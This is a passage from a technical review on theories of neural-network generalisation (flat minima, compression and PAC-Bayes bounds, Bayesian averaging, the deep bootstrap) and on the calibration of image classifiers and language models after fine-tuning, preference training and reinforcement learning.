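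With more training images, the advantage of gradient descent shrinks from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that architecture matters more as data accumulate. Most of their other comparisons showed a similar trend. However, the trend can differ if the advantage is measured as a ratio of mistakes instead of a difference in percentage points. On digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the optimiser became relatively more important. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

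The effect of network size is also unclear. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, guessed networks didn't benefit from extra width and got worse with depth. Pakman and colleagues found higher accuracy in wider networks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guessing gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a network. To their knowledge, this was the first proof that guessing can be worse than gradient descent.

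### Architectures favour simple functions

The volume hypothesis doesn't explain why good solutions should be so common. One proposed reason is that many different weight settings produce the same simple function. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each +1 or −1, and one function requires specific values for 20 of them while another requires specific values for 60. The remaining weights can take either value, so $2^{80}$ settings give the first function and $2^{40}$ give the second. A random draw is about a trillion times as likely to produce the first.

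Pakman and colleagues summarise evidence that real architectures favour simple functions. Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that the probability of drawing a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. Mingard and colleagues (2025) weakened this preference by choosing weights that make the network's output chaotic, and the networks then did worse on new data.

The preference also leads to a rough guarantee. If a random draw produces the correct function with probability $p$, guess and check needs about $1/p$ attempts at most. It therefore chooses among about $1/p$ functions, however many the architecture can represent. By the standard bound for a finite set of classifiers, one that fits all $n$ training examples has, with 95% probability, an error of at most about

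$$\frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln 20}{n}$$

For $p = 2^{-20}$ and 300 examples, this is 5.6%. If the correct function is complicated, $p$ is tiny and the guarantee is worthless.

Peleg and Hein's results are a serious objection to explaining accuracy by a preference built into the architecture, since wider networks improved only when trained by gradient descent. Such a preference can explain why a random solution is much better than chance, but apparently not all of the accuracy of a trained one. It also explains almost nothing about confidence, because doubling the range from which the last layer's weights are drawn doubles the logits without changing any function's predicted classes or its probability of being drawn.

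### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The weights of a flat minimum take fewer digits to store, so the network has a shorter description and should have less room to encode chance patterns. Researchers often suggest that gradient descent generalises well because it finds flat minima. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) gave this idea early support. It compared 40 complexity measures and found that those based on sharpness predicted the gap between training and test performance relatively well, while many based on weight size did poorly.

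Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had already shown that most definitions of flatness have a basic flaw. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the second layer's by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged, as in the calculation with $u$ and $v$. The curvature of the loss then falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$ in the first layer's weights and rises by the same factor in the second layer's. With $\alpha = 10$, the minimum becomes 100 times as sharp in some directions, but the network's accuracy and probabilities stay the same. If flatness means the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low, every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat.

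In response, researchers developed measures that such rescaling doesn't affect, with mixed results. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) covers image and language networks, mostly transformers, and finds that these measures correlate more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with performance on new data. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data from a different source. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a new measure and the generalisation gap, which it defines as the difference between training and test loss. That difference can grow through overconfidence alone, so the correlation may be weak evidence about accuracy.

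Low sharpness can be a sign of overconfidence. For a two-class classifier with one weight and one correctly classified example $x$, the curvature of cross-entropy is $x^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, but about 0.000045 at a logit of 10, which is roughly 2,000 times smaller. So if a network keeps raising its logits after fitting every label, its minimum can become flatter by this measure while its calibration gets worse.

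This may help to explain the results of Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNets, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and vision transformers with and without regularisation, and measured sharpness in two ways that resist rescaling. The regularised networks often ended in sharper minima, but were more accurate and better calibrated. This held even for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the regularised networks learned more complex functions. Another possible reason for the sharper minima is that the regularised networks' confidence on the training images was less extreme.

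Theoretical results don't support a general rule that flat solutions generalise either. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks and proved that the flattest solutions generalise in some cases. In others, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and so do methods that seek flat minima. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions generalise poorly but these methods still find ones that generalise well, so something other than flatness must influence which solutions they find.

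According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), training on more data finds solutions that are sharp when measured on the loss of a smaller training set. Training on the smaller set alone would produce a worse solution, which occupies the largest region of that loss. Flatness may therefore help explain which solution training finds on given data, but it doesn't identify the best solution that fits the data.

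### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A short description also plays a central role in a much older theory. Before seeing the data, give every possible classifier $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every classifier then satisfies

$$\text{error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

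If $h$ compresses to a file of $C$ bits, we can give it a prior weight $P(h)$ of about $2^{-C}$, which makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ about $0.69\,C$. The number of parameters doesn't matter as long as the file is small. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single classifier to a probability distribution over classifiers, which can save some bits.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such bounds already explain benign overfitting. In the best example, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) proved that, with 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, a bound this low requires that the network, which labels most of 50,000 photographs correctly, fit in a file of at most about 4,000 bits (500 bytes).

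Unlike capacity, the bounds also distinguish true labels from random ones. A random label from ten classes contains $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits, so a network needs at least 166,000 bits on average to fit 50,000 of them. The bound is then 1.07, which is uninformative, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing that generalises.

The theory works less well when a network fits a mixture of correct and wrong labels. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Even someone who knows the true classes needs 0.72 bits per example to record which labels are wrong. An interpolating classifier contains this information, so the formula typically can't give an error bound below 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. A tighter version for classifiers without training errors lowers this limit to 39%. But under the conditions of the linear theory, such a classifier's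 error can approach 20%, the lowest possible. The bounds explain why networks do well on clean photographs and worse as noise increases, but they can't show that overfitting is benign in the statisticians' sense.

Compression bounds also don't determine how confident a network will be. Doubling the logits makes the network more confident, but it adds very little to the length of the compressed file and doesn't change classification error. Cross-entropy does depend on confidence, but it has no upper limit, so the formula for the bound doesn't apply to it directly, although researchers have adapted the formula for language models.

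### The Bayesian account

Bayesian statistics uses prior weights like $P(h)$ in a different way. Instead of choosing one classifier, it averages the predictions of all of them, giving more weight to those that fit the training data $D$ better:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) used this in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* to explain good accuracy and to argue for averaging. As Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise it, for good performance the prior must include a very wide range of functions, so that a network can fit even random labels, and must favour functions that suit the problem.

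Wilson and Izmailov supported this by repeating the label-noise experiments of Zhang and colleagues with Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that put a prior directly on functions. Wilson reports that such a model fitted CIFAR-10 with no training errors even when some labels were wrong, and that its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose. The same pattern can therefore occur without gradient descent or a deep network.

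Averaging over networks also gives a reason for overconfidence. Suppose many networks fit the training data equally well, and each assigns a probability close to 1 to the class it predicts. On a training image they all predict the same class, so the average probability is also close to 1. On a new photograph, 70% of them predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog". The average gives "cat" a probability of about 0.7, but any single network has a confidence close to 1. If the prior is right, "cat" is correct in 70% of such cases, and the average is calibrated. A randomly chosen network is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, so it is both less accurate than the average and far too confident.

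The Bayesian explanation is consistent with the gap between training and test calibration, and with the good calibration of ensembles and of Clarté and colleagues' Bayesian average. However, temperature scaling removes most of the top-label calibration error of an ordinary image classifier using only one trained network. Proponents of the Bayesian explanation reply that a single temperature corrects confidence only on average, whereas disagreement between networks shows which predictions are doubtful.

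The account does less to explain why a single trained network is accurate, since ordinary training doesn't average over solutions. Guess and check draws one network from the Bayesian distribution, if networks that make any training error are given zero probability. In Peleg and Hein's tests, such a draw was clearly less accurate than a trained network. Averaging many draws might match the trained network's accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why gradient descent finds a better single network.

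### Fresh data as a standard of comparison

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2021), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, changed the question. They compared a network that reuses a fixed training set with an identical one that gets fresh examples at every step. After the same number of steps,

$$\text{error}_{\text{reused}} = \text{error}_{\text{fresh}} + \bigl(\text{error}_{\text{reused}} - \text{error}_{\text{fresh}}\bigr)$$

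where both errors are on test data. They created CIFAR-5m for this purpose, so that 100 passes over 50,000 images could be compared with one pass over 5 million. The difference in brackets was small for many architectures and training settings until the first network had almost fitted its training set. On this account, a network does well on new data because it would learn quickly from an endless supply of examples, and it fits its limited training set too late to lose much of what it has learned.

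This account is consistent with what happens on random labels. A network that sees fresh random labels learns nothing, while one that reuses the same labels memorises them, and both classify 10% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The main objection is that the account doesn't explain why convolutional networks learn quickly from fresh photographs. But it turns a question about overfitting into one about the speed of optimisation, which researchers can study without any gap between training and test data.

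Carrell and colleagues later applied the same design to confidence, and their results show that networks with similar test errors can differ in calibration.

The measure of error also matters here. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi mainly used soft error, the average probability that a network assigns to wrong classes. A calibrated two-class network that always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has a soft error of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. A network that is always completely certain but right only 82% of the time has the same soft error. Overconfidence can therefore hide a loss of accuracy in this comparison.

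### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these accounts involve the same quantity. Let $p$ be the probability that weights drawn at random from some prior fit every training label. In the volume hypothesis, $p$ is the share of weight space occupied by solutions that fit the labels. In Bayesian inference that rules out networks with training errors, $p$ is the marginal likelihood. In a PAC-Bayes bound for a network drawn at random from those that fit, the complexity term is exactly $\ln(1/p)$. If the prior favours simple functions, $p$ is large when the labels follow a simple pattern and tiny when they are random.

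Flatness belongs to the same group, since a flat minimum takes up more volume in parameter space and its weights can be specified with fewer digits. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) combines sharpness with the size of the weights in a PAC-Bayes bound, because neither is enough by itself. The overview *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a learner's preference among functions as a Bayesian prior, as implicit in the choice of architecture, and as implicit regularisation by the optimiser.

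The explanations conflict over what the optimiser adds. Neyshabur and colleagues expected most solutions that fit the training data to generalise badly, while under the volume hypothesis most generalise well. The experiments don't fully support either claim. In Peleg and Hein's tests on two digits, a typical solution was 82.8% accurate, far better than chance, but solutions found by gradient descent made nearly four fifths fewer mistakes. No one has made this comparison with an ordinary network trained on tens of thousands of photographs, because finding solutions by random guessing would take impossibly long.

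The deep bootstrap account is compatible with either explanation, because both the architecture and the optimiser affect how fast a network learns from fresh data.

### Does deep learning need a new theory of generalisation?

Wilson argues that this behaviour "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." On this view, researchers relied too much on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which penalise the size of the whole set of functions a network could learn, and overlooked bounds that depend on the particular function it does learn. Simple models behave the same way. For example, a polynomial with many terms and a stronger penalty on the higher-order ones can fit pure noise, but it also fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson still regards some things as poorly understood, including how networks learn useful measures of similarity between images and why one architecture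 works on so many kinds of data.

Wilson also argues that networks can reach respectable accuracy without an optimiser that favours certain solutions, and cites the full-batch and guess-and-check experiments. Both are weaker evidence than they first seem, because of the penalty Geiping and colleagues had to add in the full-batch experiments and the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used in the guess-and-check experiments.

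Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a puzzle remains. Classical theory has theorems that connect a small class of functions to good performance, without assuming that simple functions are more likely to be true. The newer explanations say that training picks a simple individual function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this case. The claim that simpler functions predict better resembles Occam's razor and is a substantial assumption about the data. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. A different encoding can make a short description long, and the family of curves $\sin \alpha x$ has only one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

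Sterkenburg and colleagues apply this objection to the compression bounds too. These bounds are tight only if functions with a high prior weight fit the data, and Lotfi and colleagues attribute this fit to the large amount of structure in real data sets. In Wilson's defence, the bound holds for any distribution, so the 16.6% guarantee does not depend on assuming that the world is simple. But the guarantee relies on a file of a few hundred bytes being able to label most of CIFAR-10, and Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know why it can.

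They discuss several possible answers. One is that nature is simple, but they find this too general to explain much. Another is that people create simple patterns when choosing what to photograph, sorting the pictures into classes and standardising them. A third option is to give up on a universal explanation and look for the assumptions that hold in each field.

Recent work also suggests that no single property is enough to explain generalisation. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen pairs of measures, each combining a measure of sharpness with one of complexity. Well-chosen pairs explained much of the variation in many settings, but some failures remained. They could not tell whether better measurements would remove these failures or whether a further factor was missing.

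The two sides disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the mathematics. Compression bounds explain the accuracy of some networks on clean images, if an explanation has to show that a particular trained network will do well on similar data. They cannot yet predict, before training, which architecture will learn a compressible function from a given set of photographs, and they are too loose for networks that have memorised many wrong labels.

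## Later image models and language models

A network that can reach a training loss far below its test loss tends to become overconfident, whatever its size or accuracy. If this account is right, calibration should change when developers change how they train networks. Image and language models built after 2017 provide a test, because many of them were trained with far more data, softer targets or fewer passes over each example.

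### Accurate and well-calibrated image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Developers had trained many first on a larger collection (pretraining) and then on ImageNet (fine-tuning). Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (which has only fully connected layers) and BiT (a family of large ResNets) were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks.

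Model size affected calibration less than the 2017 results suggested. In most model families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE but made far fewer mistakes. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger model had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller. Minderer and colleagues also compared such pairs when people can set aside doubtful predictions for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty in nearly all realistic cases, despite its worse calibration.

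Pretraining on more photographs made BiT more accurate but had no consistent effect on its calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a 50-layer BiT network was between 1.8 and 1.9% whether pretraining used 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million photographs. This is compatible with the overfitting account, since all these networks were ultimately fitted to the same ImageNet labels. Longer pretraining had the familiar effect of improving accuracy while worsening calibration. In a wide 101-layer network, error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

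Some differences between families remained after temperature scaling. At the same accuracy, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that this is due to architecture, perhaps the absence of convolutions. BiT's calibration was now similar to that of the ImageNet ResNets of Guo and colleagues, so these newer ResNets had been better calibrated before temperature scaling mainly because of the scale of their logits.

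Such small differences are hard to measure. With 100 bins and 40,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated model could have an average ECE of up to about 2% by chance alone. For BiT, the number of bins determined whether more accurate networks seemed better or worse calibrated after scaling. The comparison between families is more reliable, because cross-entropy and the Brier score gave similar results.

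The researchers also tested distribution shift, where new data differ from the training data. They used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Error and ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Larger models also kept their calibration better than smaller ones, the reverse of the trend on ordinary photographs.

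### Newer image models that are underconfident

Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while the vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling lowered their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%. Most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration therefore came from the scale of its logits, as in 2017, but this time the logits were too small.

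Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes but did not test them. Soft targets are a plausible cause, because training on them does not keep pushing the logits up. In the 2021 comparison, the only family trained with label smoothing was also the only strongly underconfident one. Minderer and colleagues then trained one network with different amounts of label smoothing, and more smoothing made it less confident. After temperature scaling, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption.

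Underconfidence can make a network look robust. As corruption increased, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA made more mistakes, but their ECE fell. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence, and corruption lowers these to 65% and 63%. The gap shrinks from nine percentage points to two because the initial underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that distribution shift usually causes, even though the network is no better at identifying its own mistakes.

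The same arithmetic explains why a correction can make calibration worse. If temperature scaling raises the network's confidence to 86% on ordinary photographs, its confidence on corrupted ones might rise to 75%, ten points above its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, whose ECE rose by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points after temperature scaling at the two highest levels of corruption. Temperature scaling improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, but worsened it on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. For the older ResNet and vision transformer, it improved calibration on both collections.

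### A different ranking on biomedical images

The ranking of architectures also changed with the data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained networks on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the vision transformer and BEiT on all four datasets. The researchers suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in medical images but did not isolate this effect.

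On these collections, ECE again rose with classification error, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. Networks that fit a small training set almost completely should show this pattern, because their ECE approaches their test error. This explanation is plausible for some collections but not all, since they range from 780 ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans.

The ultrasound result also needs caution because the test set is small. Even if all 780 images were test images, chance could produce an average ECE of up to about 5.5% with 15 bins, and the actual test set is smaller. The agreement across four collections is better evidence than the result from any one of them. It suggests that one cannot choose a network for medical use by its calibration on ImageNet.

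### Why next-token probabilities can be well calibrated

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. In pretraining, it learns by minimising cross-entropy on a huge body of text. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions is called a base model.

A model that trains on most of its text only once is much like the network that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh images. Its training loss is a loss on new data, so unjustified confidence raises it as much as it would raise the loss on a test set. Training and test error then stay close together, which keeps the calibration gap small too. Heavy repetition removes this protection, which is why Kim and colleagues needed much stronger weight decay for repeated text.

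In their 2025 paper on language models, Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the validation loss and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers watch the error rate instead, and often keep training while the validation loss gets worse.

A model with calibrated token probabilities may not give calibrated answers. A model asked for France's capital can reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of the answer Paris is split among these wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

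They ran more than 650 such tests, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four collections of mathematics and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although less accurate.

The explanation extends the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues that links calibration to simple corrections. Suppose the wordings of a base model's most likely answer have a total probability of 0.7, on questions where this answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of each wording so that the total is 0.6 would reduce the expected loss by 0.023 per question. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model has to lower these probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must be able to predict its likely answers before it starts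 writing.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give. On grade-school mathematics, models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, makes the final answer harder to predict, and it made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their sampled answers.

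The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. A model can learn how often people write something without learning how often it is true, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on questions about common misconceptions.

### What changes after pretraining

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% afterwards. Calibration already differed greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which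 GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down which training step harms calibration by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers by minimising cross-entropy. A version further trained on human preferences was much worse calibrated.

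Overconfidence in language models has at least three separate causes: repeated fine-tuning on a small set of examples, training for rewards or preferences that don't favour true probabilities, and asking the model to state its confidence in words. Only the first involves the overfitting seen in image classifiers.

### Repeated passes over small fine-tuning sets

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five multiple-choice question sets.

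| Data | Training examples | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 22.0% | 20.5% | 15.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 11.2% | 9.9% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 9.5% | 7.7% |

ECE is about nine tenths of the test error or more on every dataset except OpenBookQA, so the fine-tuned model was almost certain of nearly every answer, like an image classifier at the end of a long training run. The fairest comparison is between the two WinoGrande sets, which have the same test questions. With about four times as many training examples, error and ECE both fell by around six percentage points.

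The values after temperature scaling are surprisingly high. On BoolQ, they imply that the model's mean confidence was still about 98%, though its accuracy was 90%. A higher temperature would have lowered this confidence, so the search for a temperature probably stopped too early. These results don't show that temperature scaling fails on language models.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the OpenBookQA examples by whether the model could already answer them, then tracked accuracy and confidence while training on each group. When they trained on known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. When they trained on unknown examples, the two rose together. A model trained on known examples has little left to learn except greater certainty, like an image classifier that has already fitted its labels. But a training set of only known examples is also unrepresentative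 of the test set, because the model starts out right on nearly all the training examples. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from this selection rather than from repeated passes over the data.

Their remedy applies label smoothing, or a similar limit on confidence, only to examples that the model already predicts well. With label smoothing, this lowered the ECE to 2.5% on OpenBookQA and 2.0% on BoolQ, with no loss of accuracy. Limiting confidence on every example made the model less accurate because it also slowed the learning of new material.

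Fine-tuning does not always cause severe overconfidence. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models, were calibrated after fine-tuning when the test questions resembled the training data. As with image models, the degree of overconfidence depends on how far the training loss falls below the test loss.

### Rewards that do not favour true probabilities

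Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and a model that can't tell the cases apart says "yes" with probability $q$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest at $q = 0.7$. More data doesn't help, since the formula already describes unlimited new questions. A model can therefore become overconfident in this way without memorising anything.

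Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it. If the starting model outputs "yes" with probability 0.7 and the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, the best $q$ is 0.992. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the same explanation for the poor calibration of models trained with the common algorithms PPO and GRPO.

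Training on human preferences can also make language models overconfident. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one of which a person preferred. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, explain that models tend to favour the preferred reply more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one reply, the model may choose it almost every time. The researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one option whether or not it is right.

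Four open models were measured after preference training, then fine-tuned with cross-entropy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Vicuna had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the other three with direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
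| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8B | 62.3% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 43.4% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 62.1% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 63.3% | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 65.1% |

Before the correction, ECE was between a quarter and a little over half of the error rate. The models were overconfident but far from fully confident in every prediction, unlike the Llama 3 models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets.

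Fine-tuning corrected overconfidence here but caused it in the other study. Xiao and colleagues used a small learning rate and five passes over the data, and accuracy rose by only a few points, so the models probably memorised little. Cross-entropy, as a proper loss, could then pull the predicted probabilities towards the true frequencies. When the researchers also trained the models on the text of the questions, accuracy on similar questions rose to more than 80% for three of the four models. Calibration then became harder to maintain, and they had to add an explicit penalty on ECE.

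Developers now train models to reason by rewarding verifiably correct answers, but these rewards don't favour true probabilities either. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO gave about 3% higher accuracy on average, but most of its predictions still had a confidence near 1. The starting model had been just as overconfident, so in this case GRPO didn't create the problem but failed to correct it. Supervised fine-tuning gave more reliable confidence.

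### Confidence stated in words

Users of commercial models often can't see the token probabilities, so they ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "90%", is generated text, like the rest of the answer. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the number a writer would put there, and a reward for correct answers does not depend on the number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that token probabilities are not a simple substitute for stated confidence when answers are long, since they measure how likely the wording is.

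Developers can reward honest numbers directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which subtracts a penalty for miscalibration from the reward for a correct answer. With $z = 1$ for a right answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one and $c$ for the stated confidence, a common version of the reward is

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, and it is then $p^2$. For $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

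The best possible policy therefore involves no trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but training may not reach it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show that the gradients for the two aims can conflict, and they get better results by separating them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that the model learns only from the confidence values it outputs during training. If it almost never outputs "40%", it has little chance to learn that this value would get a higher reward.

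Stated confidence varies widely among 2026 models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best (lowest) score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 and was severely overconfident on two of the four kinds of question, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four.

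Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. This alone doesn't prove poor calibration, because the Brier score also includes refinement error. A model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25.

Good results on one test may not carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether the judgement was right. Stated confidence depended mainly on which model had answered.

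Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's forecasts of its own success in research mathematics. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis for which its forecast chance of success was at least 50%. Its mean forecast on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%), and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 51%.

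The forecasts were much too high, but their order was still useful, as in an image classifier with oversized logits. The model solved 3 of the 8 problems it gave an 80 to 89% chance of solving, but only 2 of the 42 it gave less than 60%. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, though this estimate is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems. The overconfidence must have a different cause from the classifier's, because an open conjecture has no known answer for a model to memorise.
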